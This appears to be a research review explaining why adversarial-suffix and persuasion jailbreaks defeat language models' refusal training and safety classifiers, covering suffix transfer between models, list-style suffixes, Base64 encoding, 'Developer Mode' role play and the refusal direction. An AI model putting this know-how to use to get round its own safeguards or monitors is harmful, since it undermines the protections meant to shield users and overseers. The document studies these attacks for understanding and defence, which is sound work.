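The noise-like instructions worked about as well as the originals. But for the two smaller models, empty instructions came within about 3 points of them, so most of the score must have come from pretraining and the answers. Only the largest model clearly benefited from the noise.

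The noise also contained many of the original words. When Duan and colleagues deleted tokens one at a time, deleting those that also occurred in the original sentence tended to change the model's final activations the most. The models may therefore have learned from ordinary keywords rather than the hidden patterns that the image theory describes.

Keywords don't explain everything. The two chatbots used in the search answered 90 percent of questions about noise-like passages correctly, compared with 48 percent when the passages were only shuffled and padded. Training on noise-like mathematics problems also led to 31.8 percent accuracy on new noise-like problems, compared with 20.6 percent after training on the original wording. So the noise has regularities of its own that a model can learn, but the feature account also requires those regularities to help on ordinary text.

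### What noise-like prompts are made of

Other researchers have looked at what such strings contain. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for prompts that make a model behave as it does after an ordinary prompt. They measured the difference between an original prompt p* and a candidate p by

d(p*, p) = average of [log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)],

where the average is over replies that the model gives to p*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when both prompts give every reply the same probability.

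For a request to describe how stars form, the garbled twin scored 4.4. The score uses natural logarithms, so a typical reply to the original was about 80 times less likely after the twin. GPT-4 read 100 of the replies and guessed a prompt that most people would accept as a paraphrase, but that guess scored 16.3, a factor of about 12 million. These factors are large because small differences at each token multiply over a long reply. Across 100 prompts, twins that the search had developed from GPT-4's guess were closer to the original than the guess was in 92 percent of cases. A garbled string can therefore preserve a prompt's effect on the model better than a fluent paraphrase does.

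Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find 20-token prompts that made Llama 2 and Vicuna produce chosen sentences. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and prompts that shared more tokens with the target did not succeed significantly more often. Some of the other tokens were related to the target's source. Prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained pieces of the word "Wikipedia", although it never appeared in the targets. This association is a good candidate for a predictive pattern, since mentions of Wikipedia probably tend to occur near encyclopedia sentences in the training data.

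The search also depended on what the models had learned about the target. It succeeded less than 3 percent of the time when the target was a string of random tokens, compared with 30 to 71 percent for Wikipedia sentences. This gap could also arise because the chosen tokens have limited control over the output. Fort found that 20 chosen tokens fix only two or three random output tokens in a small model, and a natural sentence takes fewer bits to specify than random tokens do.

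Cherepanova and Zou also report that the prompts had an entropy of 13.08, between 13.35 for random tokens and 12.06 for natural prompts. Lower entropy means more predictable text. But they pooled all the prompts before measuring entropy, so tokens that recurred across prompts would lower the figure even if the order within each prompt were random.

Researchers have to look at the training data to find out whether a pattern is predictive. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, did this with Pythia-6.9B, whose training text is public. They used a variant of GCG to find 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made the model write exactly the same continuation as an ordinary prompt. They then counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurred in the training text.

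Most pairs of adjacent tokens inside the prompts never occurred in the training data. But pairs formed by the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation were about as frequent there as pairs in natural text. The last token was also the hardest to delete or replace. The search had therefore found a pattern at the boundary that is predictive in the training data.

That result may not carry over to chatbots. Pythia continues the prompt directly, but a chatbot's marker tokens separate the suffix from the reply, so the suffix's last token is not next to the reply's first word. Counts of neighbouring pairs also miss looser associations, such as the one between "Wikipedia" and an encyclopedia sentence, which can appear in the same document without being adjacent.

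Rakotonirina and colleagues found signs of such associations. They tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens. Some tokens were fillers, which could be replaced by hundreds of others without changing the continuation. Others had only a few such substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". When a replacement changed a single word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word in 59 percent of cases, while the token it replaced was closer to the new word in 48 percent. The prompts therefore seem to work partly through the meanings of individual tokens.

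Deleting or replacing one token broke over 70 percent of Cherepanova and Zou's successful prompts, and removing the punctuation broke 97 percent. This fragility would be expected if the prompts relied on non-robust features, but also if the search had found a coincidence.

### Harmless styles that work as suffixes

Some features of ordinary replies can defeat refusal when a suffix induces them. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 rewrite the answers to 1,000 harmless requests as poems or as point-by-point lists. For each style, they optimized a single suffix to make a model give the styled answers, then added it to harmless requests not used in the optimization and to 520 harmful ones. The table gives percentages for suffixes made of real tokens, with GPT-4 as the judge.

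| Model | Suffix | Harmless replies in the intended style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | List | 87.0 | 67.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Poem | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | List | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Poem | 77.0 | 66.8 |

The results for Llama 2 are more informative because Mistral had weaker safety training. Both suffixes imposed their style about equally well on Llama 2, but only the list suffix worked as a jailbreak. Both training sets contained only compliant answers, so the optimization also favoured suffixes that made the model answer at all. The failure of the poem suffix shows that optimizing on compliant answers was not enough to ensure a jailbreak.

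Fine-tuning produced a similar pattern without any suffix. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 harmless requests, varying the style of the answers between runs. The model complied with 72.7 percent of harmful requests after training on lists, 4.9 percent after poems and 0.5 percent after a random sample of ordinary answers. The figures for Llama 2 were 80.4, 14.2 and 20.2 percent. The list style weakened refusal whether it came from a suffix or from training, so the style itself is probably part of the cause.

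Chatbots' training data may contain many helpful lists and few refusals written as lists, in which case a list format would predict compliance, but Zhao and colleagues didn't count how often each occurs. Anyone can see a list, unlike the patterns in the image experiment. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied features people can recognize and that suffixes may also exploit features people can't.

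They also did the reverse, optimizing suffixes to produce compliant replies to harmful requests and then adding them to harmless ones. One suffix made the model reply in the style of a BASIC program, and another made it repeat itself. These styles appeared in 54 to 63 percent of replies to harmless requests, and both suffixes succeeded on about 90 percent of harmful requests. Both were optimized vectors rather than real tokens, but the researchers also found some token suffixes with recognizable styles. Other suffixes had no style they could identify. Jailbreak suffixes can therefore carry a recognizable feature, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do.

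### Neurons that independent attacks share

The most direct evidence for features inside a model comes from safety classifiers, separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. Like image classifiers, they produce one label and learn it from labelled examples.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) traces GCG attacks through four classifiers related to BERT by patching activations from one run into another to see which ones change the label. In all four, the attack began in the early layers, where the small networks that process each position separately produced a signal at the suffix. Attention then carried this signal to other positions, which can include words before the suffix because BERT-type models read in both directions.

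Independently optimized attacks relied on the same small set of neurons. If each attack exploited its own accidental weakness, we would expect them to rely on different neurons. The researchers also worked out what the neurons respond to and used this to write readable text that fooled the classifiers. The readable attacks also worked on NemoGuard safety monitors, which are about ten times larger. Using the interpretation to write new attacks is a stronger test of it than finding a pattern in successful ones, because the new attacks could have failed.

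The shared neurons show that the suffixes have structure, and their success on a larger model suggests that the cause is not a quirk of one network. Showing that this structure predicts the "safe" label would require counting how often text that activates these neurons carries that label in the training data. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) report in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that safety classifiers rely heavily on keywords that correlate with their training labels, and that they perform much worse when the distribution of keywords changes.

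If GCG exploits such keywords, its attacks are predictive in a narrower sense than Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The features they studied also helped classify new photographs, whereas these keywords reflect how someone assembled a particular training set and may mislead a classifier on text from elsewhere. The keywords are closer to the chance correlations that Kuleshov and colleagues found in text classifiers. A chatbot's refusal might depend on similar shortcuts, but this study doesn't show that, because its classifiers do not write replies.

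### Rare tokens and text unlike the training data

A rival explanation is that suffixes take a model into regions that its training never covered, where its behaviour is largely accidental. Cherepanova and Zou suggest a version of this, in which refusal training does not extend to gibberish. GCG made Llama-2-7B reproduce 55 percent of a set of harmful strings, compared with 40 percent of Wikipedia sentences, and it also succeeded more often on the harmful strings with the other three models they tested. But the harmful strings may have been easier to produce partly because they were relatively predictable text for the models.

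*Between the Bars* (2024) compares gradient-based jailbreaks with text close to them in meaning. The jailbreaks were much further from what the model normally sees, and a clustering program separated the two groups without labels. But the jailbreaks were related in meaning to the outputs they caused. *Between the Bars* concludes that they are bugs that induce features, meaning abnormal text with an understandable effect inside the model.

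According to one reader's published notes, *Between the Bars* made its comparison text by replacing each token of a suffix with its nearest neighbour. The rounding experiments showed that such a replacement usually ruins an attack. The model's activations for the original suffixes and for their replacements may therefore have separated partly because the model was about to comply in one group and refuse in the other, rather than because only one group was abnormal. The notes also report that adding the average difference between the groups' activations to plain harmful requests made the model comply without a suffix, and that subtracting it made the model safer.

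*From Stories to Features* (2026) also found recognizable effects when it compared a model's activations just before the reply with and without a GCG suffix. The suffixes moved the activations towards directions that represent concepts such as producing harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher. This is more interesting than the shift towards harmful content, which any successful jailbreak would probably produce, because it suggests that the model may respond to gibberish in a way it learned from encoded text. However, these measurements don't show whether a suffix's tokens accompanied its effect in the training data.

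In the simplest version of the rival explanation, meaningless suffixes work because of individual tokens that rarely or never appeared in training. These are often called glitch tokens and, according to the same notes, were frequent in the jailbreaks. Melamed and colleagues have evidence against this for evil twins. They removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, keeping only those that occurred in a body of English text. The resulting twins were at least as close to the original prompts as the unrestricted ones. These twins therefore didn't need strange tokens, though jailbreaks may be different.

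Common tokens can still form combinations that never appear in the training text. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that this was true of most neighbouring token pairs in their prompts. But novelty alone can't explain why a suffix succeeds, because random strings are just as unfamiliar and almost all of them fail.

### Concepts that share the same activations

Superposition is another possible explanation, and it says more about which unfamiliar combinations should work. A network is in superposition when it represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The concepts can't all have perpendicular directions, so they overlap slightly. If concept i has strength aᵢ, and cᵢₜ is the cosine between its direction and that of a target concept t, the network's reading of the target is

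reading = aₜ + a₁c₁ₜ + a₂c₂ₜ + …,

where the sum covers all the other concepts. Suppose that 20 unrelated concepts are active with strength 1 and that each overlaps the target by 0.05. If all the overlaps have the same sign, they add up to 1, and the network reads the target as fully present although nothing in the input is about it. If the signs are random, the total is typically only about 0.22. An attacker can search for the combination in which they all agree, much as the attacker in the linear account matches the sign of every weight.

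In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that this interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness. Adversarial training reduced superposition both in those networks and in ResNet-18, an image classifier. They didn't test language models.

For text, superposition predicts that a suffix should activate many weak concepts, which need not be related to the reply. The feature account predicts fewer, stronger concepts that are related to the reply. The safety classifiers fit the feature account better, because independent attacks converged on a few neurons with readable meanings. The fillers in Rakotonirina and colleagues' prompts are harder to classify. Some token had to fill those positions, but many unrelated ones would do. That pattern could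 come from many small contributions, or from tokens that only keep the others at the right distance.

The two accounts are partly connected, because some overlaps between concepts come from the data. A network can benefit from giving similar directions to concepts that often occur together, and an attack that exploits this overlap uses a predictive pattern. Overlap between concepts that never occur together does no harm in training, and an attack that combines them exploits a coincidence. Researchers could tell these cases apart in models whose training text is public, such as Pythia and OLMo. They would identify the concepts that a successful suffix activates and count how often those concepts occur in the training text alongside the kind of reply the suffix causes.

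## Why a suffix found on one model works on another

GCG needs a model's gradients, which the companies behind the best-known chatbots keep private. An attacker can still search for a suffix on an open model and try it on other models. The success or failure of these attempts also helps test the theories.

### What the image theories predict

Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer between image classifiers to non-robust features that different networks learn from similar data. Tramèr and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They proposed that the directions in which an attack succeeds span a subspace of many dimensions, and that the subspaces of different classifiers overlap. This overlap is unlikely to be chance, because two random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space share no direction unless 2k is greater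 than n, and an image can have 150,528 dimensions. Zou and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues derived conditions on the data sufficient for attacks to transfer between linear models, and found evidence that the conditions hold more generally.

Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, emphasized gradients and model complexity. If an attacker moves a picture a short distance δ along the source model's gradient, the target model's loss rises by about

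δ × ‖gradient of the target‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. For unrelated gradients in 150,528 dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. The borrowed attack would then have about a four-hundredth of the effect of one made for the target. A cosine of 0.1 would give it a tenth of the effect. The target's own gradient matters too, and complex models often have larger gradients, which makes them easier to attack.

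Attacks transfer only partly, even between image classifiers. Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with ten small gradient steps and fooled it on 99.6 percent of pictures. The same altered pictures fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5 percent of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a very different design, 7.5 percent. A single large step fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2 percent of pictures and VGG-16 on 54.6 percent, so the extra steps seem to fit the attack to the model it was made on. One of the methods designed for transfer fooled VGG-16 on 84.6 percent of pictures and the transformer on 46.3 percent. These tests counted any wrong label as a success, which is an easier goal than a jailbreak.

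The geometric accounts are hard to apply to text. Two language models often have embeddings of different dimensions, in which case the angle between their gradients is undefined. They may also split the same suffix into different tokens. The feature account avoids these problems because two models can learn the same pattern in text even if they represent it differently.

### How reliably suffixes transfer

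Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on 25 harmful requests at once. They used two sizes of the open chatbot Vicuna and, for one suffix, added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tested the suffixes on the commercial chatbots of 2023 with 388 other requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Chatbot | No suffix | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
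|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column, which has the most striking figures, shows how often an attacker succeeds when given several tries. The two columns before it are better evidence of whether a particular suffix transfers. The rates for PaLM 2 are high partly because the researchers checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

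Transfer to the commercial chatbots rose during the first half of the search and then declined, although the loss on the source models did not get worse. As with the ten-step image attack, further optimization probably exploited details of the source models that the targets did not share.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the same groups of source models against a wider range of open targets. They optimized three suffixes for each group and measured how much the suffixes raised the attack's success rate, using a safety classifier to judge the replies. The suffixes transferred to some models, including MPT-7B for two of the three groups, but the average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. All three had been through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between replies,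 whereas most of the other targets had only learned to imitate suitable replies.

Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes are impossible. Both studies found that some suffixes transfer to some models, and Meade and colleagues' results show how much the success rate depends on the target model.

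Suffixes optimized on preference-trained models did not transfer consistently either, even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. This is weaker evidence against transfer, because many of these suffixes barely worked even on the model they were optimized on. Those optimized on the larger Llama 2 raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average. But Zou and colleagues found a suffix for the smaller Llama 2 that worked on 84 percent of new requests. The studies used different judges, but Meade and colleagues also saw large differences between repeated searches on the same model.

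*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for an attack designed to transfer. Suffixes found on Llama-3-8B succeeded 38 percent of the time on that model, 20 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 14 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11 percent on GPT-4.1 mini. Suffixes found on Vicuna-13B succeeded 81 percent of the time on that model but only 1 to 3 percent on the three commercial models. High success on the source model does not guarantee transfer, and suffixes from a model that is harder to break may transfer better. The target models are all older than the frontier models of late 2026.

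In the same study, suffixes optimized on three open models never succeeded on defended versions of those models, which differed only by a small set of added weights. Du and colleagues had fine-tuned these versions to mislead suffix searches, by making certain rare tokens look promising during a search while steering the model towards harmless replies. The result shows that this defence blocks suffixes made for the undefended model, but it does not show whether a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning would also prevent transfer.

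### What a transferred suffix does inside the target

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that distinguish successful transfers. They studied both transfer between requests on one model and transfer between models. Let a be the model's activation at the end of a harmful request, a′ the activation when a suffix follows the request, and r the model's refusal direction. They define three quantities:

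refusal connectivity = a · r

suffix push = a · r − a′ · r

orthogonal shift = the length of (a′ − a) after removing its component along r.

Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, r. Push measures how much the suffix lowers that value, and orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves the activation perpendicular to r. For example, if r is (1, 0) and the suffix moves the activation from (5, 2) to (2, 6), the connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

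The researchers used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests for which it was not optimized, which gave 990,000 observations per model. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + β × feature + request term + suffix term.

The last two terms account for differences in how easy requests are to jailbreak and how strong suffixes are. The researchers scaled every feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so β measures the effect of a typical difference in that feature. They first tested each feature alone, then all three together with their interactions.

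| Coefficient β | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Connectivity, alone | 0.31 | −1.54 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Connectivity, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |

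Push predicts success in every model. One extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds by 3.6 in Llama 3.2 and by 35 in Llama 2. A 1 percent chance of success would rise to 3.5 percent in Llama 3.2 and to 26 percent in Llama 2. The role of orthogonal shift is less clear, because its coefficient changes sign in two of the models when the regression also includes push.

On its own, connectivity has a significant effect only in Vicuna, but with the other features included, it significantly lowers the odds of a successful jailbreak in three models. The relation between connectivity and push can explain this. The activation that remains along the refusal direction, a′ · r, equals connectivity minus push. If success depended only on that remainder, connectivity would have a negative coefficient in the regression and push a positive one, as they do here. Much of the result may therefore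 mean that a jailbreak succeeds when little activation remains along the direction that controls refusal.

Similarity between requests mattered much less. A suffix made for one request was slightly more likely to work on another with a similar meaning, but similarity explained less than 5 percent of the variance in every model. Differences between individual requests and suffixes explained far more. Some suffixes failed on the request GCG had optimized them for but succeeded on others.

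Between models, the pattern held in one direction. For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the coefficients were 1.34 for push and −1.26 for connectivity, both statistically significant. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, no feature had a significant effect. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successes, which gives the regression little data, so the result is not good evidence of a different mechanism. When they reworded requests or changed the search objective, success rates generally moved as the regressions predicted, though the effects were modest.

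These results don't fully explain why suffixes transfer between models. Push is measured inside the target model, so computing it requires running the suffix on the target, and anyone who does that can read the reply to see whether the attack worked. Push helps identify which suffixes will transfer, but it doesn't explain why a suffix optimized on Llama 3.2 should lower Qwen's activation along Qwen's own refusal direction. A theory that explained this would have to predict the push in the target from facts about the source model and how the two models are related.

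### Similar representations and distilled models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, come closer to such a prediction. They compared 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and took the activation at the end of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is

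(neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either model).

If 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. This measure works for models whose activations have different dimensions, where the angle between gradients is undefined. Using harmless prompts keeps the measure largely separate from the models' refusal training.

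The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten replies to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. They defined a jailbreak's strength on the source model as the average harmfulness score of its replies, and counted it as successful on the target model if any reply scored at least 0.5. They then tested how well strength on the source distinguished the jailbreaks that succeeded on the target from those that failed.

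A jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted transfer well for every pair of very similar models. For less similar pairs, it predicted transfer well in some cases, but results varied widely. The relationship was tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters. Source strength could rank the jailbreaks accurately even if only a few transferred, so these results don't show how many transfer.

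A correlation could also arise because similar models have had similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). They fine-tuned three students on a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included each student's own refusals, to preserve its ability to refuse, but none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one student-teacher pair and by between 0.10 and 0.12 in the others.

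Attacks on the students then transferred better to their teachers. This held for both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new GCG suffixes optimized on the students, at every level of source strength tested. The experiment supports the feature account because imitating harmless replies was enough to make the students' weaknesses more like their teachers'.

The distillation experiment doesn't show that similarity at the measured layer causes the better transfer. Similarity levelled off early in training, and changes in transfer did not closely follow it. For the GCG comparison, the researchers used the best version of each student from the training run, which may favour distillation somewhat. A useful control would train the same student on an unrelated model's replies and check whether transfer to the original teacher still improved.

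Zou and colleagues suggested distillation as a cause in 2023, because Vicuna had learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and its suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5. Their results only partly support this. The better Vicuna suffix worked as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, and nearly as well on PaLM 2, a Google model with no such link to Vicuna (though the attack had eight chances per request on PaLM 2). They also report that suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's replies had the highest average success across a group of commercial chatbots. But if distillation were the cause, those suffixes should do better on Claude in particular, and an average over several chatbots cannot show whether they did.

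The later figures from Du and colleagues do not fit the suggestion well. Suffixes from Vicuna succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo only 2 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for suffixes from Llama 3. These figures are not a clean test, because the attack was different and OpenAI may have made its model more resistant after Zou and colleagues disclosed their results.

A model trained to imitate another can also learn its refusals without learning its robustness. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on conversations with replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to only 0.2 percent of plain harmful requests, compared with none for the original chatbot. But GCG found effective suffixes for the fine-tuned model within the first few steps, while the original was much harder to break. A distilled model may therefore have weaknesses its teacher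 lacks as well as some they share, and suffixes that exploit the unshared ones would fail on the teacher.

### Images that jailbreak one model but not another

If shared features were enough for transfer, attacks should transfer easily between models built from the same parts. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open models that accept images as well as text. In these models, a connector converts an image network's output into vectors that the language model takes as input. They used gradient descent to find images that made a model comply with harmful requests.

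Every optimized image worked on the model it was made for within 500 steps, and also worked on new requests. But the images did not transfer to other models, even when the two models shared an image network or a language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

Attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. Four models started from identical weights, including the connector's, and then trained on overlapping data. An image made for one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others' replies from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent for the model it was made for. Further training weakened the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data produced a score of about 40 percent on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30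 percent without an attack. This is better evidence about ordinary training than the *TrapSuffix* result, though it concerns images rather than suffixes.

Image jailbreaks may fail to transfer because an image gives the attacker too much freedom. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one and reached the same loss. If successful images were rare, finding one that worked on all eight should have been harder. So many images probably work on all eight that nothing steers the search toward one that also works on a ninth. Attacks on image classifiers, which allow only small changes, and attacks that use a 20-token suffix leave less freedom, so those searches may have to rely more on weaknesses that several models share.

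How the connector is trained may also matter. Two of the models started from identical weights, but in one the connector and language model were trained together, while in the other the connector was first trained alone. An image made for the first model did not work on the second, and neither did an image optimized against eight close relatives of the second. Attacking eight close relatives produced strong transfer to every other target in that experiment. Training the connector separately may change how the language model receives a picture, so that the same pixels have a different effect.

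A text suffix does not pass through a connector. Language models embed its tokens differently, but each model learned its embeddings from how people use the same words and word fragments. An optimized image, like an embedding-space attack, can produce vectors unlike any the language model received in training. So the discreteness of text, which makes attacks hard to find, may also make the successful ones more likely to transfer.

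## Whether persuasion and meaningless strings exploit the same weakness

Many jailbreaks need no search program. A user can tell a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, put the request inside a story, or argue that there is a good reason to answer. People can understand these prompts, whereas a GCG suffix is mostly gibberish. An explanation of suffixes should also help to explain persuasion if both exploit the same weakness. Otherwise, the image theories can at best explain the suffixes.

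### Two causes in safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks. They called the first competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. One of their attacks tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training rewards the model for following this harmless-looking instruction, and in ordinary text refusals rarely follow such an opening.

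Under this attack, the 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 22 percent of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6 percent when the required opening was only "Hello!". A second attack banned the usual wording of refusals and succeeded on 25 percent of the requests. Reversing its rules reduced that to zero. Role-play prompts exploit the same conflict by giving detailed instructions on how to play the character.

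The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 answered 34 percent of the encoded requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3 percent, mainly because it could not decode them. The theory predicts this difference, because the attack works only if the model can decode the request.

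The two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues propose, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, depend on what training rewarded and which inputs it covered, not on how far the attacker's prompt is from the original. They also point out that jailbreaks are meant to elicit a capability, while most earlier adversarial examples were meant to cause an error. Among the image theories, the one about sample size is closest to mismatched generalization, because both explain failures by a shortage of training examples. But the sample-size theory concerns inputs close to the training data, and a Base64 message is not close to any ordinary request.

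The two causes only partly explain why adversarial suffixes work. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. This exploits the model's tendency to continue as it began, even though no instruction asks for that opening. Gibberish also falls outside what safety training covered, but novelty alone doesn't explain why a suffix works.

Training against one kind of attack did not protect a model from the others. Claude v1.3, a 2023 model that had probably learned to refuse harmful role play, refused every harmful request made through role-play prompts, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75 percent of requests. It also refused a harmless request placed in those prompts. Yet it answered 38 percent of the requests encoded in Base64, and at least one of 28 attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*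 (2026) extends this reasoning to combined attacks and proposes that a model can resist several techniques separately but still fail when an attacker uses them together.

### Probes and vectors that compare attack methods

If successful jailbreaks had a common signature inside the model, a detector trained on some methods should also detect others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on five open models with 10,800 prompts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and probably including the plain requests as well. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. Random guessing would be right half the time.

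On new prompts made with methods from the training data, the probes were over 80 percent accurate for three models and at least 70 percent accurate for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70 percent, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes for a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning did consistently better.

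Nonlinear probes, which can detect combinations of activation values that a weighted sum would miss, also had trouble with unfamiliar attack methods. But when the researchers used probes to guide changes to a model's activations, the nonlinear probes altered its compliance more reliably than the linear ones. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods work through different nonlinear features, though they acknowledge their probes could have missed one shared by all methods.

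Another, simpler explanation for the poor transfer is that the probes may only identify which jailbreak method was used. If one method succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, such a probe can predict success with 90 percent accuracy without detecting why either method works. It would fail on a new method even if all jailbreaks shared a mechanism.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found evidence for a shared mechanism. For each type of jailbreak, they computed a vector by averaging the difference between a model's activations with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted this vector from the model's activations while it processed other types of jailbreak. In the study's 2024 version, this reduced the other types' success rates to between 0 and 14 percent, compared with 57 to 71 percent with a random vector. Vectors from jailbreaks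 attributed to one of Wei and colleagues' two causes also worked against jailbreaks attributed to the other, and one of the vectors came from GCG suffixes. Effective jailbreaks also tended to make the model represent the request as less harmful, but the types that did this most were not consistently the ones that succeeded most often.

The two studies reach different conclusions, but their results are compatible if role-play prompts and suffixes share one component of their effect on a model's activations and differ in the others. Suppose that a role-play prompt shifts an activation by (3, 4, 0) and a suffix shifts it by (3, 0, 4), where the first number measures movement away from refusal (the push that predicted which suffixes transfer). A probe trained on role play may rely on the second number, which is zero for the suffix, and so fail to transfer. Subtracting the role-play shift from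 the suffix's shift leaves (0, −4, 4), which has no movement away from refusal, so the vector does transfer.

On this reading, the vector experiment shows that different attacks produce a similar change, but not that they produce it in the same way. A strong enough push towards refusal should stop almost any jailbreak, whatever its cause, since Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse even harmless requests.

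Different attacks could cause the same change in a model if refusal depends on a small part of the network. In *SoK*, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) looked for that part in three open models by altering individual components and checking whether the safety of the reply changed. The components that affected safety were mostly in layers 2 to 12, and only 1 to 2 percent of neurons had a causal effect.

### Which parts of a readable prompt matter

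In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tried to explain jailbreaks one at a time, because averages over many prompts can hide differences between them. They compared each successful jailbreak with the plain request, which the model refused. At each step, they replaced the jailbreak's activation at one token, along one interpretable direction, with the value from the refused request. They chose the replacement that should bring the probabilities for the reply's first token closest to those of the refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the first token of the refusal took about six replacements on average.

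One readable prompt told the model it was in a privileged "Developer Mode" and then asked for help with an illegal purchase. Two replacements in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a concept that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a concept that responds to harmless requests for computer code. The developer story seems to have made the request look partly like ordinary programming.

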